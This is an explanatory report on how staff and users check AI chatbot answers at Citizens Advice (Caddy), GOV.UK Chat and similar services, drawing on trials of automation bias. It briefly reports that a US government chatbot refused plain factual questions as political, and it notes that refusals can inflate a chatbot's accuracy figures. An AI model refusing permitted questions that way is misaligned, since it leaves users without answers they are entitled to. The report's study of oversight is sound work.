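Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 independent local charities in England and Wales that advise people on benefits, debt, housing and similar problems. Its chatbot, Caddy, drafts answers for advisers, and clients never use it. Advisers in training used to send difficult questions to a supervisor by chat, but supervisors could not keep up as demand grew.

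The local group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built the first version of Caddy in about four weeks. *Building Caddy*, published by SCVO, the membership body for Scottish charities, reports that the sturdier version took about a year because volunteers worked on it for roughly two days a week. The British government's Incubator for AI (i.AI) helped develop it. UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* reports that the partners first introduced it at two centres in Greater Manchester.

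While dealing with a client, an adviser types a question into the office's ordinary chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK and the network's guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor gives the draft a thumbs up or thumbs down and can add comments or corrections. According to i.AI's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in their own words.

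Signpost moderators send the drafts they approve directly to users. Citizens Advice has a further safeguard, because the approved answer goes to an adviser who has heard the client's story and may realise that the answer does not fit. But the adviser asked because they did not know the answer, and a supervisor has just endorsed it, so they have little reason to doubt it.

i.AI evaluated Caddy in a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool and who works without it. The pilot ran for four to six weeks in six local offices, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, which reports a talk by Stuart Pearson of the local group. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. On i.AI's project page, *Caddy*,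 the main result is that 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. An approved answer came back in about four minutes. Compared with the control group, advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

A randomised trial is stronger evidence than anything the International Rescue Committee has given for Signpost, but this one is hard to judge because i.AI's summary omits the number of advisers, the size of the control group and whether advisers, calls or whole offices were randomised. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), a general account of its methods, i.AI admits that people in control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test. Randomising whole teams makes this less likely. But with six offices, that might mean only three in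 each group, and one unusually busy office could distort the comparison.

The outcomes also rely on advisers' self-reports. Advisers knew whether they had Caddy, and a quick reply endorsed by a supervisor might make anyone feel more confident, whether or not the reply was correct. i.AI's standard measures include the accuracy of a tool's output compared with that of a person doing the same task. The published results for Caddy do not include this comparison, so they do not show whether clients received more correct advice.

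The accounts of time saved do not fully agree either. Stanford Law School reports that response time fell from ten minutes to four and calls this a 50% reduction, though it is 60%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), which carries a Sky News report, says average call length fell from eight minutes to four, which is 50%. The two measures are not interchangeable, because a call includes the conversation with the client, and the 50% in the Stanford account may have come from the call-length figures. The accounts agree on about four minutes for an approved answer, so that figure is safer to use.

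Some drafts were rejected because Caddy could search only two websites, which did not always cover specialised welfare or debt cases. The share of usable drafts therefore probably varied a good deal by subject, and an office that mainly handles complicated debt cases should not expect 80%. Caddy also did poorly with vague questions. The team considered adding sources, training advisers to ask better questions and letting Caddy ask for missing details.

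### When the supervisor becomes the bottleneck

Caddy was meant to reduce supervisors' workload, but it sent them a draft answer to approve for every question. Some advisers did not want to wait and asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. In March 2025, Citizens Advice was exploring letting experienced advisers do this.

Whether it would be safe depends on what the adviser already knows. An experienced housing adviser who asks Caddy to confirm a notice period can probably spot a bad answer. The same adviser asking about an unfamiliar disability benefit is in much the same position as a trainee, and could approve a wrong answer because it sounds right. A rule based on subject as well as years of service would handle this better, but an office would have to record who may approve what.

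Caddy's role in immigration advice is a further obstacle to letting advisers approve its answers themselves. In Britain, organisations need accreditation to give such advice. SCVO reports that Citizens Advice considered Caddy compliant because it did not advise anyone directly and a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validated every response. Self-approval would weaken that argument unless the adviser was also qualified.

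By 2026 more than 40 local offices were using Caddy and over 70 were waiting for it. On its page *Building better frontline services*, i.AI says Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed", whereas in earlier descriptions a supervisor checked every one. The change could equally mean that experienced advisers now approve some answers themselves or that software decides which drafts a supervisor sees, or it could just be loose wording. The page also gives a 90% approval rating from advisers. This measures their opinion of the tool, so it does not mean that the share of usable drafts has risen from 80% to 90%.

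At a call centre in Ethiopia, oversight already depends on the agents who deliver the AI's answers. Village health workers ring the centre about difficult cases, and the agents relay answers from a system built by IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation. The system answers in Amharic, based on health ministry guidelines. Twenty agents had handled 2,095 consultations for 408 health workers, according to data.org. Data.org mentions no second person who approves the answers and gives no error rate, so the project shows that the arrangement can operate but not whether it is safe.

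Citizens Advice also planned to reduce the number of drafts that supervisors must check by building a bank of "100% accurate" answers. Supervisors would check each answer once, and advisers could then use it without further review. If this worked, Caddy might answer simple questions from the public.

For those questions, Caddy would work much like a keyword chatbot, with the same risk of mismatched and outdated answers. Staff would read fewer drafts but would have to keep the stored answers up to date. That is probably worthwhile for questions that hundreds of people ask in the same form, but not for questions that depend on a client's circumstances.

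### How much time approval saves

Approval saves staff time only if checking drafts and fixing the bad ones is quicker than writing answers. Let *w* be the minutes a moderator needs to answer a question unaided, *r* the minutes to review a draft, and *f* the extra minutes to fix a bad one. The usable-draft rate, *p*, is the share of drafts that staff can pass on unchanged.

The moderator reviews every draft, which takes *r* minutes each time. The remaining share of drafts, 1 − *p*, needs fixing, at *f* minutes each. The average time per answer, *T*, is therefore:

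*T* = *r* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Approval saves time when *T* is less than *w*. In an invented example, writing an answer takes six minutes, reviewing a draft takes two, fixing a bad one takes six, and 75% of drafts are usable. For 100 questions, the moderator spends 200 minutes reviewing drafts and 25 × 6 = 150 minutes fixing the bad ones. The total is 350 minutes, or 3.5 minutes per answer, compared with 600 minutes without the chatbot.

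With these values, a moderator could answer about 71% more questions per hour, which is close to the gain reported for Signpost. A gain of that size is therefore plausible when 75% of drafts are usable. Signpost's moderators may not have taken two minutes per review, though, because *T* would also be 3.5 if review took three minutes and repairs took two.

Repairs take an average of 1.5 minutes per answer, so the saving disappears once review takes 4.5 minutes. The total is then six minutes, as long as writing a new answer. When a bad draft takes as long to fix as a new answer takes to write, this break-even point is *p* × *w*, here 0.75 × 6. A moderator who opens every link, checks the date of each page and looks for missing exceptions could well need 4.5 minutes.

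By the same rule, review can save the most time on questions that would take long to answer from scratch. If a moderator knows the opening hours and can type them in one minute, review saves time only if it takes less than 45 seconds. If an unfamiliar question would need 20 minutes of research, review can take up to 15 minutes. But unfamiliar questions are also the ones on which the moderator is least likely to notice a mistake without doing some of that research.

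*T* measures only staff time, and the person asking may wait much longer. If ten questions arrive together and one moderator takes 3.5 minutes over each, the last person waits 35 minutes. The wait would be an hour if the moderator worked unaided, but 35 minutes is still too long for a live conversation with a chatbot. Someone who writes at night waits until morning however short *T* is, unless the service employs moderators overnight.

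Caddy's four minutes cannot be used as *r* or *T* in the formula. They run from the adviser's question to the approved answer, so they include the time Caddy takes to write the draft and any delay before a supervisor looks at it. If the adviser stays on the line with the client, the answer also takes up to four minutes of the adviser's time on top of the supervisor's review. Citizens Advice would need to measure the adviser's time and the supervisor's time separately to know how many staff minutes Caddy saves.

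### Faulty answers that get through

The formula for *T* assumes that reviewers find every fault, which nobody does. Let *d* be the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch. The share of all answers that are faulty and still reach users is then:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If 75% of drafts are usable and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, five out of 100 people receive a faulty answer (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05), compared with 25 if the chatbot sent the same drafts directly. The 80% is invented, like the times above, and neither i.AI nor the International Rescue Committee gives a measured figure for its pilot.

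Staff spend no time fixing faults that the reviewer misses, so poor reviewing makes a service look more efficient. The table uses the same invented values and changes only the share of faults that reviewers catch, assuming that they never reject a good draft.

| Share of faults caught | Drafts approved unchanged | Staff minutes per answer | Faulty answers that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 3.5 | 0% |
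| 80% | 80% | 3.2 | 5% |
| 40% | 90% | 2.6 | 15% |

The reviewers in the bottom row miss faults, but a manager who saw only the two middle columns would think they were doing best, because they approve the most drafts and take the least time. In practice they might be even faster, because people often miss faults by reading quickly.

Caddy's 80% is the share of drafts that supervisors approved, although Stanford Law School treats it as the share of correct answers. If the supervisors caught every fault and rejected no good drafts, 80% of the drafts were sound. If they rejected no good drafts but caught only half of the faults, 40% of the drafts were faulty, and 20% of all drafts reached advisers with a fault in them. There is no reason to think Caddy's supervisors missed that many, but the approval rate alone cannot rule it out. To find out, someone would have to recheck a sample of the approved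 answers without knowing what the supervisors had decided.

Better drafts reduce the number of faulty answers sent, though perhaps by less than the formula predicts. If the usable-draft rate rises from 75% to 90% and reviewers still catch 80% of the faulty drafts, the faulty drafts that get approved fall from 5% to 2% of all drafts. But a reviewer who has approved twenty good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully. If reviewers then catch only half of the faulty drafts, the figure returns to 5%.

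The formula also counts all faults equally. Under Signpost's criteria, a draft fails if it tells someone to go to an office or if it doesn't refer a person in danger to an expert. An organisation could calculate the share separately for serious faults, such as wrong deadlines and missed signs of danger, and decide how much time to spend reviewing answers to each kind of question. It might require the moderator to open the source page for the refugee's appeal, but only to read the draft quickly for a question about the shop's opening hours.

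Whether a 5% error rate is acceptable depends partly on how often staff make mistakes when they write the answers themselves. They do make some, and Signpost built the chatbot partly to stop moderators from citing old information. If unaided moderators gave faulty answers 8% of the time, approving the chatbot's answers would be safer as well as faster, but if their rate were 2%, it would save time and let more errors through. The published results of the two pilots don't include an error rate for staff working without the chatbot.

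## How well staff notice wrong answers

People who check automated advice often miss faults because of *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, defines this as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it.

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of *commission*) or to overlook a problem because the system did not point it out (an error of *omission*). A moderator makes the first kind of error by sending the refugee last year's appeal deadline because it is in the draft, and the second by sending her a draft that never mentions the appeal. The review *For the record*, which covers software that drafts medical notes, suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot.

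### What makes reviewers miss more

Rejecting a draft usually takes more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. Participants with a favourable view of AI also corrected less, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A moderator can approve a draft with one click but may need several minutes to replace it, so a long queue of messages encourages approval.

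Staff are worse at noticing wrong answers on unfamiliar subjects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Working in a foreign language probably has a similar effect. A moderator who reads Pashto fairly well may follow the general meaning of a draft but miss a word that changes "you can appeal" to "you cannot appeal".

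Many people suspect that fluent text also makes reviewers less alert to errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one. Time pressure barely changed this rate, but it made the errors larger. The 560 include assessments in which the AI's advice was right, so 7% understates how often experts followed wrong advice when they received it. Long shifts may well do more damage than a short deadline, but an experiment of an hour or less can't show this.

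### An experiment with food-assistance caseworkers

The evidence closest to the work of an aid agency or advice charity concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. They had four years' experience on average and helped people with many programmes besides SNAP.

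Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were difficult because the researchers based them on errors that government agencies commonly make. Two SNAP quality-control experts confirmed each answer. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other help.

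The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer 45 questions alone and 94 to answer them with a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The suggestions came from language models, but the researchers selected them in advance and decided how many would be wrong, from none to 21. When they had several wrong suggestions for a question, they used the most plausible one.

Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, and those who saw a chatbot's suggestions got 70%. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the average to 57%. The best ones, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised it to 76%.

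These averages include many correct suggestions, so the team looked separately at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong one. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly without a suggestion, 73% with a right suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. Those who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly worse than random guessing, which would have scored 20% to 25% because each question had four or five options.

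Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions. Caseworkers who worked alone got 75% of these right, and a wrong suggestion cut that by about two-thirds. Many of the caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion presumably knew the right answer but abandoned it. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

These figures give a rough idea of how good a chatbot has to be before its suggestions help. If *a* is the share of suggestions that are right, caseworkers gain on the 35 questions when

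73*a* + 18.5(1 − *a*) > 38,

which is true once *a* exceeds about 36%. On the easy questions alone, the same calculation gives about 80%. A service might therefore do better to show drafts only for questions its staff find hard, and let them answer the routine ones themselves.

The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was close to zero (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and this rate did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even with a chatbot that was always right. Telling staff to be more suspicious would therefore have prevented some errors and caused others.

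Gosciak and colleagues did not test approval before sending, and reviewers in a real service would probably do better than the caseworkers in their study. Signpost's moderators see links to the sources and can look things up, whereas these caseworkers had only their memory. Some caseworkers may also have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong option. But if reviewers caught wrong answers only as often as these caseworkers answered correctly, approval would stop fewer than one in five. About 37% of participants also failed a check on whether they were reading closely, but the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers have competing demands on their attention at work too.

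Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the experiment, also describes the experiment in a case study, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. In it, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report that accuracy improved by an average of 40%. This is a relative gain, roughly the rise from 49% to 70%, and their summary leaves out the effect of wrong suggestions. They also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. At that rate, staff would see too few wrong answers to learn where the chatbot is weak.

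### Doctors, radiologists and the general public

Much of the other evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT along with their usual resources. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the others received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

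Across all six cases, the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 23 percentage points, twice the overall gap. The doctors had taken a course on AI's weaknesses, but it was not enough to protect them. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

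*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The public did no better in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which 308 American adults answered obscure factual questions with the help of a language model. The table shows these results alongside those for the caseworkers.

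| Participants | Right answers without a suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP caseworkers (35 questions) | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | Not given | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | Not given | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | Not given | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| American adults, bare answers without sources | Under 50% on each question, in a pilot with 50 people | 67.2% | 21.8% |

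The effect is probably in the same direction for chatbot reviewers, but its size may differ. A radiologist has to judge an image, whereas a moderator can often look up the rule. The researchers also made errors much more common than they would be in a good service, and participants knew that no patient or client would suffer.

Some evidence suggests that staff are better at noticing wrong answers when they are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result. It concludes that a lack of incentive may explain much of the bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because the SNAP caseworkers and the radiologists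 were professionals answering questions close to their own work.

### Why better drafts can make the remaining faults harder to catch

Suppose a moderator reviews 50 drafts a day. If 75% of the drafts are usable, about 12 are faulty. If the service improves until 98% are usable, only one is faulty. The moderator then has less reason to expect a fault in any particular draft, and less practice at finding one.

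The remaining faults are also likely to be harder to see. Developers tend to notice and fix crude errors first, such as an answer about the wrong country. They are more likely to overlook a draft that gives the right deadline for most people but leaves out an exception.

The experiments only partly support this account. The radiologists saw ten right suggestions before the first wrong one, but no comparison group saw errors from the start, so the effect of those ten is unknown. The SNAP caseworkers followed accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often, so there is no sign that rare errors made them less careful. But they answered only 45 questions, while a moderator may read thousands of drafts.

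If 98% of drafts are usable, at most two people in 100 get a faulty answer even if the moderator catches nothing, but finding each error takes a lot of staff time. At two minutes a draft, a moderator spends 100 minutes reading for every faulty draft in the queue, or 200 minutes for every one caught if they notice only half. This strengthens the case for matching review time to the harm an error could do.

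### Green's objection, and a reply

If reviewers miss this much, requiring a person to check the output may protect less than it seems to. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that require or recommend such checks. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

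He argues that the policies assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most research suggests that they cannot do this reliably. In his view, requiring human oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm look safe, so agencies can adopt it without dealing with its faults. If someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the mistake.

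This could happen with a chatbot. The log would record that a particular moderator approved an answer giving the refugee an outdated deadline, but probably not that someone else had left the old leaflet in the knowledge base, or that a manager had set a target of 30 drafts an hour.

Green proposes that agencies justify each high-stakes use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before they start. He does not want to abandon human oversight or ban government algorithms. An agency with a chatbot could gather some of this evidence by measuring, before launch, how many faulty drafts its reviewers catch.

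A case from Allegheny County in the United States suggests that oversight can work under better conditions. Staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. Some scores were wrong because of a technical fault that the county discovered only later. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

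These workers had their own information, because they knew what the caller had said and could open the family's records. They had the authority to disagree with the scores, although overriding the highest ones required a second signature. The case provides less evidence about the role of time or feedback. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so following them would often have done little harm.

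It may also be a favourable case, because a risk score is a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found people ignoring algorithms when the task is to predict the future, and trusting them too much when the task has a knowable answer. Checking an appeal deadline is a task of the second kind. However, the 2025 survey suggests the opposite pattern, since most of its studies that found automation bias involved predictions.

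When a question has a knowable answer, the reviewer has something to check the draft against. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. The correct text of such a note is what the speaker said. A moderator with the current rule open beside the draft is in a similar position, while one who relies on memory is closer to the SNAP caseworkers. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly where an agency requires approval but gives reviewers neither good sources nor the time to read them.

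Feedback should help too. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people rely less on an algorithm after they repeatedly see it make the same mistake. Moderators can learn to rely less on the chatbot in this way only if someone tells them which of the answers they approved were wrong.

### Remedies and the time they take

The simplest remedy is to show the source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding three links beneath a wrong answer without an explanation raised participants' accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8%. When the wrong answer included an explanation, as most chatbot drafts do, the links raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 23.1%. The links added about 11 to 30 seconds per question, with the longer times for wrong answers.

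Participants opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers, and the links might have helped more if they had used them more often. A service can print the relevant passage and its date next to the draft so that staff don't have to open a link. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research on automation bias, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone.

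According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the draft also reduces over-reliance. It does not eliminate the problem, since the experts who judged tissue samples made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. The order may also make little difference to overall accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

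A moderator who writes a complete reply before seeing the chatbot's draft loses all the time the chatbot was meant to save. Writing down only the most important fact, such as "fourteen days", before the draft appears would be quicker. The SNAP caseworkers who worked alone took a median of 38 seconds to choose an answer, so half a minute to a minute seems a reasonable estimate for this step. If the moderator can't answer, they know they need to read the source.

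A service can also plant drafts with known errors among the real ones. The trials with doctors measured performance this way, and a manager could do the same. Planting one draft for every 20 real ones, at two minutes per review, adds six seconds of staff time per real answer. Getting a precise estimate takes time, though. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way.

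The software must prevent planted drafts from reaching users. Managers should also count how many good drafts each reviewer rejects, because someone who fears the test can pass it by rejecting everything. Showing reviewers the errors they missed would give them feedback they otherwise lack, but the trials did not test whether this helps them catch later errors. *Bias in the Loop* suggests looking for people who accept or reject every suggestion, which takes no reviewer time. This check would not identify someone who reads carelessly but rejects a draft now and then.

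Less evidence supports rotating staff between review and other work. The SNAP caseworkers answered faster as the test went on, and Gosciak and colleagues think fatigue may be one reason. But those with suggestions became slightly more accurate, and at the median pace the whole test took less than half an hour. The test cannot show how long a moderator should review drafts before changing tasks. If each change takes five minutes and happens every two hours, rotation takes about 4% of staff time. A service with only one moderator who reads Dari cannot rotate that work.

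Sending hard topics to specialists has somewhat better support. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Years of experience made little difference among the SNAP caseworkers, who worked across so many programmes that long service did not necessarily mean expert knowledge of SNAP. This is another reason to assign drafts by subject and not just by seniority.

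If software recognises the topic and sends the draft straight to a specialist, the check need not take extra staff time, though the user may wait longer. If a general moderator first reads each draft and passes one in ten to a specialist, and each reading takes two minutes, the second reading adds an average of 12 seconds of staff time per answer.

Software can also help reviewers decide where to look closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in general tests, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings and lights were based on the average judgement of three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others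 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The doctors saw both kinds of information together, so the trial does not show which one helped. Reading a coloured light takes a second or two, and most of the extra time would go into checking the drafts marked red. The risk is in the drafts marked green. If the rating models rely on the same outdated source as the draft, they may miss its error, and the green light would then give the moderator one more reason to send it.

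## Checking answers after they have been sent

When a chatbot sends its answers directly, people get a reply within seconds at any hour, but no member of staff has read it. Staff check the answers later, and usually only some of them. This arrangement, called *review after sending*, is often the only practical one for a service that receives thousands of questions a week.

### From the first check to the corrected page

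Software does the earliest checking. In GOV.UK Chat, it searches each question for text that looks like a phone number, an email address or a bank card number. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user, according to the transparency record that GDS published in October 2025. If the refugee with the blocked food card typed a 16-digit card number, a check like this would probably classify it as a bank card number and reject her message. Another check blocks harmful or inappropriate questions.

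A second language model reads each answer the first one writes, and the user receives the answer only if it passes. On GOV.UK Chat, this check looks for unsuitable language or tone, and for advice, which the chatbot is not supposed to give. A reporter for the consumer organisation Which? apparently triggered it by asking how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. On her third attempt, the chatbot replied that its response did not meet the content guidelines.

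Such checks make users wait longer. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. GDS would like to show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its checks, presumably because they need the finished text.

While the service is running, monitoring software flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to review. Staff also need to read some answers that the software did not flag, because it can only flag what it recognises. The usual method is to draw a random sample.

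Someone who knows the subject then scores each sampled answer. GDS developed six criteria for GOV.UK Chat. An answer is *grounded* if it follows the pages the system retrieved, *factually accurate* if all its facts agree with GOV.UK, and *factually complete* if it includes every necessary detail. The other criteria cover relevance, consistency and the risk of inappropriate answers. If a chatbot told the refugee she could appeal at the card office but left out the deadline, the answer might be grounded and accurate, but it would be incomplete.

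The last step is to correct the cause of the wrong answers. In trials of AI Answers, a generative chatbot for the Canadian government's websites, departments scored answers about their own subjects. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which runs the chatbot, reports that every department taking part in the third trial found faults in its own web pages this way. The employment department, for example, found outdated instructions for submitting forms. Correcting such a page also helps people who never use the chatbot.

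Checking answers after they have been sent does not help people who have already read a wrong one. Staff could send them corrections if the organisation kept their contact details with the conversations. Which? reports that the British government stores GOV.UK Chat conversations separately from users' login identities. This protects users' privacy, but it probably prevents staff from sending them corrections.

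### Reading the logs of rule-based and keyword chatbots

Staff have already approved the wording of a rule-based or keyword chatbot's answers, so they mainly search the transcripts for unanswered questions and wrong matches. Wrong matches are easier to find when the log is sorted by answer. An editor can read the last 50 questions that led to the text on forgotten PINs in a few minutes, and "my food card is dead" will stand out.

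Errors in a stored text are also easy to trace. If the text gave last year's appeal deadline, staff can use the log to find every conversation in which the chatbot sent it. A generative chatbot may give one person the right deadline and the next person the wrong one, even if they ask in the same words. Staff who find one bad answer therefore have to search for similar questions and read each reply.

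### GOV.UK Chat from pilot to release

GDS tested GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots. In the first, which began in 2024, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. Staff scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs, the latter equal to about 4.5% of the number of questions asked. They also gave 99 people five timed tasks each and asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week. In the second pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that fell within the scope of government guidance.

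GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%, and credits better language models and its data scientists. It counts an answer as accurate only if the answer meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed answered only part of the question.

This is a stricter test than counting false statements. But GDS does not say how many of the failures were minor gaps and how many could have made someone lose a benefit. It used automated tools as well as subject experts to assess answers, so people may not have read all 1,338. It also does not say which questions it used for the 76% benchmark. If the later questions were easier, they explain part of the improvement.

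In the web pilot, the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how a user phrased a question. GDS then enabled it to ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers the chatbot gave, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) received an accurate answer.

The combined figure is useful because a chatbot can become more accurate by refusing difficult questions. Refusal is also a quick way to deal with awkward answers after launch. Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot* reports that the American government's new chatbot soon began declining some questions as political, including the factual question of whether the president had been impeached.

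During the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into an inappropriate response, and its automated checks stopped them all. The count includes only attempts that GDS recognised. It is also weak evidence of how well the checks catch ordinary mistakes, such as an incomplete answer to an honest question.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that the chatbot performed as it had in the recent pilot. GDS does not say how many of these answers it reviewed. Use could grow quickly, since *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app has 563,000 registered users. Using the chatbot is optional, and it cannot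 yet transfer users to an adviser.

Outside testers soon found serious errors. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot common tax questions (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). The chatbot correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would arise. The giver may in fact owe tax, because the rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value.

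LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% for tax questions. LITRG does not give the number of questions and acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than the government's. One possible reason for a lower score is that the chatbot does not use the tax authority's technical manuals, as Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out.

### Asking users to check

GDS names the user under "human review" in its transparency record for GOV.UK Chat. Users see which pages an answer came from, and GDS encourages them to check those pages. The record says that a GDS team also monitors and analyses the chatbot's answers. But no member of staff reads an answer before the user does, so only the user can catch a mistake in time to avoid acting on it.

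The Government Digital Service's (GDS) own research suggests that some users are poorly prepared for this. In early tests, people often overestimated the chatbot's accuracy because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Some believed that answers based on GOV.UK information could not be wrong, and others that they would spot any error. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes how the team replaced a warning page with a series of timed messages. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. This was much higher than before, though GDS had changed the question. More than a fifth still did not understand this after seeing the messages.

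The Government Digital Service (GDS) has since condensed the three introductory messages it used on the web to explain the technology and its possible errors into one for the app. New app users also see three screens, one of which tells them to check answers against the sources, according to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). GDS still called the chatbot experimental in August 2026.

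It has not published how often users open the links. The American adults who answered factual questions in the experiment opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers. People with a benefit or a tax bill at stake have more reason to check, but many will be reading on a phone and in a hurry.

Some errors give users no reason to look further. LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter heating payment, and the answer began with a plain "no". The chatbot only later suggested checking whether the person's income was above the threshold, which applies to total taxable income and not just the pension. When Which? asked about rental income, the reply mentioned the £1,000 tax-free allowance but not that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses. A new landlord who doesn't know about this choice is unlikely to notice the omission.

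Unlike staff who read the log later, users know their own circumstances. The pensioner knows whether she also has income from savings. A chatbot could make better use of this by asking about other income first, or by putting the condition in the opening sentence of its answer.

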